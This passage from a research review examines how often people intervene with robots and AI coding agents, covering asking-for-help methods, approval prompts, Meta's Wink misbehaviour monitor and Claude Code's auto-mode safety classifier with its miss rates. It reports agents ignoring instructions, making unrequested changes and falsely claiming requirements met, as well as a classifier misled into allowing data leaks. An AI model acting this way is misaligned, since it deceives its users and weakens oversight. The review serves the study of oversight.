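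A study with ten people suggests that switching between tasks substantially reduces how much people get done. Each participant looked after three simulated robots and played a card-matching game whenever none of them needed help. With ThriftyDAgger, participants handled 7.9 interventions per session, compared with 22.1 under SafeDAgger, although they spent only about a quarter fewer steps at the controls. They found 33.0 pairs of cards instead of 17.7, and the robots completed 9.2 tasks instead of 3.0. LazyDAgger fell between the two, with 20.9 pairs and 5.1 tasks.

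A budget is easier to state than a probability of error, but it makes the request rate a poor sign of learning. The robot asks for help in its worst 1% of moments, so if its policy improves and the software recalculates the thresholds, it will keep asking about as often. In the ring task, the robot asked for more takeovers per successful attempt with the finished policy than during training (1.35 against 0.88), though people controlled it for about half as many steps. With that help, it succeeded in all 20 attempts. Requests can also exceed the budget because each warning sign has its own 1%, and together the signs led to requests at 1.94% of steps.

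ThriftyDAgger had a smaller advantage on a real surgical robot that had to lay a cable around four pegs. Its policy succeeded without human help in 12 of 15 attempts, compared with 10 of 15 for HG-DAgger's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Asking when more than one action is plausible

Two years later, *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) addressed robots that use a language model to plan their steps. A language model can be confident and wrong, so its confidence can't be used directly as 1 − *p*. The paper's system, KnowNo, corrects for this using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's confidence into a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one. KnowNo acts if the set contains only one action and asks for help if it contains several.

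*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a successor, sets out how the calibration works. With the simplest way of scoring, it goes like this:

1. The developer collects *N* situations in which the right action is known.
2. For each one, she records 1 minus the model's confidence in the right action. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. She chooses a tolerated miss rate *ε*, sorts the scores from low to high, and takes the one at position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up.
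4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action whose score is no higher than that.

With 99 situations and a miss rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th score. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every action to which the model gives at least 20% confidence. Suppose someone asks for "the cup" when there are two on the table. If the model gives 55% to the red cup and 35% to the blue one, the robot keeps both options and asks for help. If it gives them 90% and 6%, the robot keeps only the red cup and brings it.

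The set is guaranteed to contain the right action at least 90% of the time, even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. But this guarantee covers less than it may seem to.

The guarantee is an average over situations, so a robot could be right in all of the easy 90% and wrong in all of the hard 10% and still meet it. The new situations must also come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, so a robot calibrated in one kitchen has no guarantee in another. Retraining causes a similar problem because it changes the model's confidence, which makes the old cut-off invalid. An agent that learns from every correction would need someone to label fresh calibration examples each time.

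The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the robot asks for help. A robot with a poor model keeps many actions in its set and asks constantly, and the 90% guarantee still holds. The guarantee also requires the person to choose correctly when the robot asks.

The method also doesn't determine which miss rate to choose. In the 40-minute example, a miss rate of 10% allows an average loss of up to 4 minutes per task, while asking every time would take only one. The miss rate would have to be 2.5% or lower to keep the allowed loss within that one minute. For a robot fetching cups, 10% may be sensible.

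Later work has mostly kept the method and changed what goes into it. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, checks a robot's possible actions against the instruction. The scoring penalises the model for leaving out any suitable action, so that it asks the user about all the plausible choices instead of guessing what she left unsaid. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model itself to produce smaller sets. This lowers the number of requests at the same coverage, making it one of the few ways to cut questions without accepting more errors. The paper reports fewer requests than with the methods it was compared with.

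These methods measure the agent's uncertainty about its own choice but rarely account for the person who will answer. Of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, only ten modelled uncertainty about the human, such as whether she relies too much on the system or knows enough to decide.

### Many robots and few people

In a warehouse, several robots may need help at once, and one robot's request can delay help for the others. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a ranking problem. At every time step, its software gives each robot a priority score and sends available operators to the robots with the highest scores. Operators stay with a robot for a minimum time so that they aren't sent back and forth, and a robot with a score of zero gets no help even if an operator is available.

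Their preferred ranking puts robots that can't continue first, such as one that has fallen over and needs a person to set it upright. The robots least certain what to do come next, followed by those most likely to get stuck soon.

The ranking is different at the start of training, when operators leave fallen robots where they are and spend their time steering the others, in effect choosing *V* over *L*. While the policy is poor, a robot set upright will soon fall again, but a demonstration improves the policy that all the robots share.

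To compare rankings, Hoque and colleagues propose a measure called return on human effort:

return = (*M* / *N*) × total reward ÷ (1 + human time),

where *M* is the number of people and *N* the number of robots. In their experiments, every completed task earned a reward of 1, and they counted human time in hundreds of steps. Suppose two people look after four robots. If the robots complete 60 tasks with 300 steps of help, the return is ½ × 60 ÷ 4 = 7.5. If they complete 80 tasks with 700 steps of help, it drops to 5, even though more work got done. Four robots that complete only 20 tasks with no help at all would score 10. The measure therefore needs the number of completed tasks beside it, which Hoque and colleagues do report.

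They simulated 100 robots with ten supervisors on three tasks: a humanoid walking, a four-legged robot walking and a robot hand turning a cube. The supervisors were programs already trained to do the tasks well. On all three, the robots completed the most tasks and earned the highest return under the preferred ranking, with up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. With the cube, however, the lead in return was smaller, and the robots needed more resets than under other rankings. The cube task was too hard for the robots to do alone in the time available, so they mostly dropped the cube again after a reset.

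In the only test with people, two people helped four real robot arms over the internet as the arms pushed a block around a board. The preferred ranking again performed best, but by a small margin. Hoque and colleagues suggest that a robot's uncertainty is harder to interpret when it learns from people. If two pushes are equally good, a person may choose either, and a robot trained on those choices will be unsure which to make even though it doesn't need help.

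Their model also assumes that operators are equally skilled, always know what is going on and can switch between robots without delay. The ThriftyDAgger study gives good reason to doubt that switching is immediate, so a real fleet would probably get less from each minute of human time.

### Software agents that could ask but didn't

Language-model agents don't need a special channel for requests, because they can write a question at any time. The trouble is that they may not recognise when they need to. In *ProSoftArena*'s test of collaboration, human experts were on hand while two models worked on tasks in the code editor VSCode. These are the results for the harder tasks, those that called for a complete piece of work:

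| | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Success without help | 26.7% | 6.7% |
| Success when the agent could ask | 33.3% | 13.3% |
| Requests per task | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Success when the expert could take over | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Takeovers per task | 2.9 | 3.9 |

These success rates are all consistent with a total of 15 tasks. If there were 15, being able to ask for help let each model complete one more task. Neither model asked for help on the easier tasks, although GPT-5 failed 44% of them and Qwen2.5-VL failed 61%.

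Both models should have asked for help far more often, according to the decision rule. GPT-5 failed nearly three quarters of the harder tasks when it worked alone. At that rate, a question that would prevent the failure is worth asking if a failed task is just 1.4 times as bad as the interruption. The few requests took under three seconds of the expert's time per task on average, compared with 47.5 seconds for GPT-5's takeovers, not counting the time the expert spent watching. The result shows that giving an agent a way to ask doesn't ensure that it asks often enough, though both models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may judge their limits better.

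### Learning when to ask, and then from the answer

One response is to train the agent to ask. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans*, built a system called HILA, in which several copies of a small language model work on a problem together. In each round, a copy can endorse another's solution, write a new one or defer to an expert. It earns a reward if the resulting answer is correct, minus a small charge for writing a new solution and a larger one for deferring. Deferring therefore pays, compared with endorsing a solution, when

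chance that the expert is right − chance that the endorsed solution is right > charge for deferring.

This is the decision rule with the penalty for an error set to 1, and without the assumption that the expert's answer is always right. But the reward has no term for *V*. HILA does learn from the expert's solutions, because a second stage of training makes the model more likely to reproduce them. However, it isn't rewarded for choosing questions whose answers will be useful again, so it will tend to ask too rarely about recurring problems.

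Yang and colleagues measured how often the system deferred, and how often it was right, at each stage of training:

| Stage | School maths: deferred / correct | Competition maths: deferred / correct | General knowledge: deferred / correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29% / 88.2% | 24% / 33.3% | 19% / 68.3% |
| After learning when to ask | 26% / 88.4% | 20% / 32.5% | 15% / 70.5% |
| After also learning from the answers | 17% / 89.9% | 12% / 35.8% | 5% / 73.6% |

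Learning when to ask made a modest difference. The larger drop came when the model also trained on the expert's solutions, and accuracy rose at the same time. (The competition figures fit a total of 120 answers, which would make the gain there only three answers.)

An agent should ask for help less often because it has become better at the work, but the penalty for deferring could also have taught this system to stop asking when it still needed help. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this doesn't fully explain the drop in requests, because the model did improve. When they gave school maths problems to a single copy of it, with no expert to ask, it solved 72.8% before training and 82.1% afterwards.

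However, the expert in these experiments was another language model, GPT-4o-mini. It replies at once, however often it is asked, with a full solution that is ready for training. A person might take an hour to reply and then write only "use the other formula". HILA did worse with a weaker expert, GPT-3.5, and better with a stronger one, GPT-4o. Calculating the training reward also requires problems with known answers, which most office work doesn't provide.

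### Predicting when a user would step in

Another approach predicts what the user will do instead of relying on the agent's self-assessment. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people as each completed 20 tasks with an agent that operates a web browser. The participants stepped in to correct mistakes, to get the agent past awkward menus, and to add preferences they hadn't mentioned. Some thought to name a brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing a different one. An agent couldn't tell from its confidence in its own plan that it should ask about the brand.

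People also differed in how they worked with the agent. Some never stepped in, and some stepped in late and finished the task themselves. Others took turns with the agent throughout, or made a quick correction and gave control back. The right moment to ask therefore depends on the user as well as the task.

Huq and colleagues trained models to predict at each step whether the user would intervene, and tested them on 251 steps. The best model was right at 85.3% of steps. Always predicting no intervention would score the same, because users intervened at only 37 steps. Accuracy is a poor measure here, since it treats a missed intervention and a needless question as equally bad. The published scores imply that the best model predicted an intervention at 16 steps, was right at eight of them, and missed the other 29 interventions. Claude 4 Sonnet, without this training, caught 12 interventions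 but predicted one at 67 steps.

People intervened at half of the steps where the trained model predicted they would, so asking at those steps is worthwhile if missing an intervention is more than twice as bad as asking a question. But people also intervened at 29 (12%) of the 235 steps where the model predicted they wouldn't. If missing an intervention is more than about eight times as bad as asking a question, asking at every step would be better than relying on the model.

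The researchers then added such predictors to the browsing agent to create PlowPilot, which asks for help only when the model predicts that the user will step in. It is otherwise identical to the earlier version. Sixteen people used PlowPilot and rated it 36.8% higher, on average, than the original 20 participants had rated the earlier version. Only four of the sixteen had used both versions, so the other twelve couldn't compare them. The four who accepted the invitation to return may have been those who already liked the agent. The ratings also don't show whether people had to step in less often.

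A deeper limitation of predicting interventions is that an intervention isn't the same as an error. If the user is watching and would have stepped in anyway, a question saves her only the trouble of noticing the problem. The harmful errors are the ones she wouldn't have noticed, but in the training data those steps count as ones where the agent was right to continue. An agent that learns from this data will ask about the things its user already checks, so it will seldom ask a careless user anything.

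## Do people intervene less as software agents are used for longer?

Whether people intervene less over time depends on which people and which kinds of intervention are counted. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) studied the company's own coding agent, Claude Code. It found that Anthropic's staff stepped in less often over a few months, while customers interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience with it.

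### Fewer interventions among Anthropic's staff

Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If interventions had fallen only because staff were letting more mistakes through, the success rate should have fallen too.

The two figures cover different work, though. The success rate is for the most difficult of four categories of session, while the intervention figure is an average per session. If staff opened more short sessions for easy jobs, or split one project across several sessions, the average would fall even if no task needed less help. Claude itself sorted the sessions by difficulty and judged which tasks had succeeded.

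Anthropic also released several new models during those months and says that Claude Code improves daily, so the fall may not have come from people's corrections.

### How auto-approval and interruptions can both rise

Claude Code normally asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can let it approve its own actions. Customers with fewer than 50 sessions behind them did this in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Interruptions became more common as well, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is everything the agent does between a user's message and its next stop.)

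These trends are compatible because auto-approval changes how a person objects. Someone who reviews each step can refuse a bad one before it happens, so she seldom needs to interrupt. With auto-approval on, she has to interrupt the agent while it works. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring them. That fits *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey in which 57% of developers said they watch an agent's output and intervene when needed.

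The change of method probably doesn't explain the whole rise, however. Suppose people interrupt *x*% of turns when they approve each action and *y*% when they don't, and experience changes neither number. If all sessions have the same number of turns, then

0.8*x* + 0.2*y* = 5 for new users, and

0.6*x* + 0.4*y* = 9 for experienced ones.

This gives *x* = 1 and *y* = 21, so people would have to be interrupting 21 times as often with auto-approval on. It seems more likely that something else also raises the interruption rate. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input.

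The two groups may also contain different kinds of people. The figures cover only customers who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to let an agent run from their first week, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

More auto-approval doesn't necessarily mean more trust, either. Some users may take a while to change the default setting. Others may be tired of clicking, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

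Users can interrupt an agent more often and still do less work. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up study published in June, a typical session had about four turns, with around ten agent actions in each. Interrupting 5% of turns would mean 0.2 interruptions per session, and 9% would mean 0.36, while approving each action could take up to 40 decisions. Approvals don't count as interventions, so a user who turns on auto-approval and interrupts nearly twice as often may still spend much less effort.

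### The agent's questions and the corrections that follow a turn

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and its questions increased faster with complexity than people's interruptions did. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason. These were the most common:

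| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
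| To request a password or other access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step herself | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

At least 19% of the interruptions therefore had little to do with a mistake. The users had what they needed, wanted to do the next part themselves or had changed their minds. An agent that learned perfectly from every correction would still be interrupted for these reasons.

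Anthropic also cautions that some of the agent's questions may be unnecessary or badly timed, and that product features such as a planning mode may prompt others.

By contrast, *SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of real users' sessions with coding agents, found no clear change over time in how often users interrupted, which they did in 3.5–5.2% of turns. After about 46% of prompts, users waited for the agent to finish and then wrote a correction. The agents stopped to ask far less often than Anthropic had reported.

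Interruptions are a small part of how people steer a coding agent. Users interrupted or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts, and leaving out interruptions would lower that figure by only about four percentage points. If a user's interruptions rose from 5% to 9% while her later corrections fell from 46% to 40%, she would be intervening slightly less overall, but someone who looked only at interruptions would conclude that she was intervening more.

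Some repairs don't appear in the conversation. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study of 6,000 sessions in which only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the final version. The agents may have replaced some of the rest, but programmers presumably deleted or rewrote part of it without telling the agent.

### A randomised test at Meta

The trends at Anthropic have many possible causes, and *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested one of them. The program Wink, used at Meta, checks at regular intervals whether a coding agent is ignoring instructions, making changes nobody asked for, repeating itself or repeatedly calling a tool incorrectly. When it detects one of these problems, it adds advice to the conversation, which the agent receives but the engineer doesn't see.

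For 15 days, Meta turned Wink on for half of its live traffic. Engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session with Wink than without it. If Wink had no effect, a difference at least this large would come up by chance about 1.4% of the time.

The effect is much smaller than the 39% fall among Anthropic's staff, but its cause is much clearer. Both halves of the traffic ran during the same two weeks, and random assignment makes the people, tasks and models similar on average. A new model or a week of unusually hard work would affect both halves about equally, so it couldn't explain the difference.

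A before-and-after comparison lacks this protection. Suppose Anthropic had introduced a tool in August that reduced interventions by the same 4.2%. The tool alone would have lowered the average from 5.4 to about 5.2 per session, but anyone comparing August with December would have seen a fall to 3.3 and could easily have credited the tool with all of it.

When Wink gave advice once in a session, a language model judged that the agent had recovered in 90.9% of cases. This figure is misleading beside the 4.2% improvement because it has no comparison group, and some of those agents would have recovered anyway. Nanda and colleagues noticed that late advice sometimes reached an agent that was already back on course.

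In a separate experiment, Wink detected misbehaviour in 18.6% of its checks when it gave no advice and in 15.1% when it did. The rate was nearly a fifth lower with advice, but interventions didn't fall in the same proportion. Engineers also step in for reasons that Wink doesn't address. Its advice can add to their work, because an agent that has strayed from its instructions sometimes responds to the advice by stopping to consult the user.

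The evidence for fewer interventions is reasonably good but not overwhelming. Nanda and colleagues tested four outcomes, and the p-value for this one (0.014) would narrowly miss the threshold under a strict correction for multiple tests (0.0125). None of the four outcomes shows whether the finished code was correct, so engineers might have stepped in less often because the agent seemed to be making progress, even if its final work was no better.

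Wink also doesn't learn from the person it is helping. Its designers wrote its categories of misbehaviour after studying hundreds of sessions that users had marked with a "Dislike", so users' complaints improved the system through the designers' analysis.

### The help that agents still need

*Atria Dawn* (Guo, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes how 56 people worked with agents to develop a large language model. Participants recalled the most serious difficulty in each of their tasks, and the response was known for 588 of these difficulties. A person's intervention allowed work to resume in 76.0% of those cases, the agent recovered by itself in 23.0%, and 1.0% stayed unresolved.

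People rarely took the work out of the agent's hands:

| What the person did | Share of the 588 tasks |
|---|---|
| Added context or clarified the requirements | 35.2% |
| Diagnosed the problem or changed the method | 34.7% |
| Edited part of the work | 3.2% |
| Took over | 0.7% |

People took over only four tasks (0.7%), but the agents still depended on them to explain what the agents had misunderstood or what to try instead. Counting only takeovers, as many robot studies do, would make these agents seem to work almost independently. Similarly, when an agent's output needed substantial changes, the agent made them after human feedback in 75.4% of cases, and a person edited the output directly in 19.2%.

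The 76.0% figure covers only tasks with a recorded difficulty. Across all 769 task records, a person resolved the main difficulty in 447, or 58%. Memory may also distort the figures, since people are likely to remember a problem they had to solve better than one the agent fixed while they were doing something else.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reached a similar result with a different method. An automated classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at tasks set by the company's researchers, and grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention.

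This figure counts only successful tasks and leaves out those whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. Because it is a share of tasks, the total amount of help could have fallen considerably while the figure stayed above half.

The two companies and the Atria Dawn team collected these figures on their own projects, and they have an interest in showing that their agents are capable. Their reports that agents still need human help are therefore more credible than a claim that agents no longer need it would have been. But their staff are not typical users, and people elsewhere may need to help more because they know less about how agents fail.

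### Better models

Nanda and colleagues also compared how often two Claude models misbehaved in everyday use at Meta:

| Problem | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 18.69% | 13.19% |
| Made unrequested changes | 6.55% | 5.20% |
| Got stuck in a loop | 2.18% | 3.59% |
| Kept making faulty tool calls | 10.99% | 11.08% |

Opus followed instructions better but got stuck more often. The difference in tool calls could easily be chance. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, developers said they intervene mainly when an agent departs from the task's intent, scope or direction. Opus reduced those problems, so switching to Opus would probably reduce interventions. The comparison isn't randomised, though, so engineers may have picked Opus for different work.

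The longest agent turns in Anthropic's data, roughly the top one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between late September 2025 and early January 2026. Anthropic argues that better models were only part of the cause. The growth was steady, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that people were also giving the agent more freedom.

This is fairly weak evidence, since many users may take weeks to adopt a new model or discover what it can do. The typical turn also stayed around 45 seconds throughout. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled and, Anthropic suspects, people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

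### Different tasks and busier users

The June follow-up, which covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, found that the work itself changed. The share of work devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share devoted to writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. Anthropic also estimated what each job would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average estimate rose by 27%.

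If more valuable tasks are harder, this shift should raise the intervention rate. But if people interrupt a report less often than a bug fix, the change in the mix of tasks would lower it. An average over all sessions can't show which effect is larger. Comparing similar tasks in each month would help, as long as the categories are narrow enough to separate easy bugs from difficult ones.

Users change as well. In the June study, an expert's prompt led to about 12 agent actions and a novice's to about five, so better instructions may reduce the need to step in. But the comparison is partly circular, because Claude rated users' expertise from the conversation, based partly on whether the user corrected the agent or the other way around.

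People who run more agents at once also have less attention for each. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Even if its researchers had only supervised agents, they could have given each hour of agent work only about 19 minutes of attention. If the number of agents doubled, that limit would halve, whether or not the agents had improved.

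In the Atria Dawn project, the median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5 among 22 participants over four weeks in August and September 2026. That is a drop from about nine prompts per 100 actions to 3.5. The Atria Dawn team warns against treating this as growing autonomy, because people still made the decisions and each decision set off more work.

### Learning from corrections

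Robots in several trials needed less help after retraining on people's takeovers. The field data on software agents contain no similar result. The Atria Dawn team suspects that little learning took place in its project. Later tasks "needed comparable diagnoses again", it writes, because the lesson stayed in one session or its records, and it was the human researcher who carried it into the next task. This is the team's impression, and it counted difficulties without tracking how often the same one came back.

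The closest case to a long deployment with lasting corrections comes from Meta. In *MLE Agents*, Li, Liang and Raj (2026) had agents propose and test changes to a model that ranks search suggestions. In an early version, an agent tried eight adjustments of the same kind, and all failed. The engineers then added that approach to a stored list of failed approaches, and the agent turned to other ideas. People could also add suggestions or change the objective without stopping the work.

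A later version used such a list throughout a 31-day campaign and had 29.6% of its proposals accepted, compared with 15.6% in the earlier campaign. Li and colleagues kept the underlying language model fixed, so a better model can't explain the increase. But they also changed the objective, the search budget and the format of the agent's instructions, and they say the comparison wasn't controlled. The system also added its own failed experiments to the list, so any improvement due to the list wouldn't come entirely from human corrections. The acceptance rate measures the quality of the proposals, and Li and colleagues don't report how often people intervened.

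Long studies of the people who use these tools are rare too. A review of 39 studies found that most research in the area doesn't track people over time, according to *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which followed professional engineers for six months.

Field data can therefore be used to isolate the effect of a particular tool, as in Meta's test of Wink, but not yet to separate the effect of learning from the effects of better models, different tasks and changing habits. A company that can turn Wink on for half its traffic could also turn on a memory of corrections for half, and discard the corrections from the other half. The test would have to last longer than 15 days, because people need time to teach the agent something and then meet the same situation again. Each person would also have to stay in the same group throughout, because anyone who switched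 out of the memory group would lose the corrections she had given.

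## What does feedback cost the person who gives it, and when does it pay off?

Working with an agent takes a person's time in five ways. She watches it or reviews its finished work, stops her own work when it needs her, works out what went wrong, corrects it, and sometimes teaches it to do better next time. The intervention rate is a fair guide to the time taken by interruptions, diagnosis and correction, because these happen only when she steps in. It doesn't reflect the time she spends watching or reviewing, which she has to do even when there is nothing to correct.

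Suppose a programmer gives a coding agent ten tasks in January and ten similar ones in June. She reviews each result for 10 minutes. For each intervention, she spends 3 minutes switching away from her own work and back, 4 minutes finding the cause and 2 minutes correcting it. In January she also spends 6 minutes on each of two lessons for the agent to retain.

| | January (10 interventions) | June (2 interventions) |
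|---|---|---|
| Reviewing | 100 min | 100 min |
| Switching | 30 min | 6 min |
| Finding the cause | 40 min | 8 min |
| Correcting | 20 min | 4 min |
| Teaching | 12 min | 0 min |
| Total | 202 min | 118 min |

The intervention rate falls by 80%, but the time she spends falls by only 42%, and reviewing now takes up 85% of that time. To save much more, she would have to review less, which is safe only if she can tell which results need a review. This can be easier with one agent than with another that has almost the same error rate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, probably because the second gave better signs of when it was wrong.

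### Where developers' oversight time goes

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most of the 17 used coding agents daily. The developers spent time on instructions and plans beforehand, gave the agent small tasks, and reviewed the results. They rarely watched an agent while it worked.

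Teaching an agent took continual effort. One developer considered the file of standing instructions the most important part of working with an agent, and said it needed constant maintenance. Others planned the work with the agent, or wrote the crucial piece of code themselves, to avoid having to fix it later.

Reviewing was hard because the developers hadn't written the code. One wanted to change just a font size and had to spend quite some time understanding the agent's code first. Corrections also led to more reviewing, because the agent might have changed something else while fixing the problem. If a review takes 10 minutes and a correction 2, a task that needs two rounds of correction takes 34 minutes of the developer's time instead of 10. Fewer interventions can therefore reduce reviewing time too. If the programmer in the example had reviewed everything again after each correction,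 her reviewing time would have dropped from 200 minutes to 120.

The developers saved time by assuming that the agent had followed the agreed plan, taking passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimming for anything odd. Some also trusted the agent more in areas they didn't know well, where they were least able to catch its mistakes. The developers were experienced, worked at well-resourced companies, and mostly delegated small tasks. An agent that works alone for hours may require different oversight.

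### How many errors people catch

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants used or checked Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and lists its steps as it goes.

In the opening study, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 results were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer.

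The researchers then compared ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They often accepted a wrong answer because the steps seemed reasonable. The list took longer to check. The comparison is rough because each design was used with different tasks.

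Finally, the researchers built the list into a new interface and tested it against the ordinary one. Each participant judged four answers with each interface, two of which were wrong, and had about five minutes per answer.

| | Ordinary interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

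Going by the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. Accuracy rose slightly with the new interface only because people judged correct answers better; they had rejected two of these with the ordinary one. The new interface seems to have saved time without helping people catch more errors, and it made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. With so few participants, the time saving could be chance, and the confidence result is borderline. People may have been falsely confident because the interface put a green tick beside any requirement the agent claimed to have met, even if it hadn't.

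People can also check a lot without checking the right thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. For example, the code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's bill.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the required tests, but in only 35 did they run a targeted check that could have exposed the defect, such as entering a charge followed by an equal refund. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed the defect.

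They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. Some of the extra time went into repairing the code, so the result doesn't show that five more minutes of review would have caught the other defects. But it suggests that a quick review takes less time partly because it misses defects.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

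Approval prompts split oversight into many small decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of its coding agent's permission prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

An approval rate can't show whether people read the prompts. Suppose 30 of 1,000 proposed actions are harmful. A careful user who refuses exactly those 30 and a careless user who refuses 30 at random both approve 97%, but the careless user lets through about 29 of the harmful ones. To measure attention, researchers have to know which actions the user should have refused.

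Anthropic had a research vendor test whether 1,053 paid testers would refuse a dangerous command. In each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

This is much better evidence of inattention than the 93%, though the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was promoting a replacement for the prompts.

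Many users admit that they don't read every permission request. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

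Yet 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. According to Anthropic, users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, but reviewing it replaces dozens of small decisions with one substantial one. However, an agent can depart from a sensible plan, and the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often assumed that it hadn't.

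Even careful reading doesn't help if an approval prompt contains too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but, once approved, allows whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the 290 reports the paper examined. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

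### Replacing prompts with a classifier

Claude Code's auto mode passes the riskier actions to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow them. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder don't need its approval. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's reasoning, because a persuasive justification could mislead it. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower check then reconsiders the flagged ones. Anthropic published these error rates:

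| Error | Fast filter alone | With the slower check |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked a harmless action (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed an action that went beyond what the user wanted (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed an attempt to leak data (1,000 invented cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check reduces needless blocks from 85 to 4 per 1,000 harmless actions, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. Most needless blocks don't take up the user's time, because the agent usually looks for another way to do the job. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

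The 17% is about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate is uncertain. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic warns that the classifier can't replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

In the later test, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the paid testers. It did far better than people who were mostly approving commands without much review, but the test doesn't show how it compares with a careful reviewer. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't assigned to the two modes at random, so some of the gap may come from differences in who used each mode and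 for what.

By November 2026, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). That change alone reduces approvals, so a drop in approvals isn't evidence of learning.

### When a lesson pays for itself

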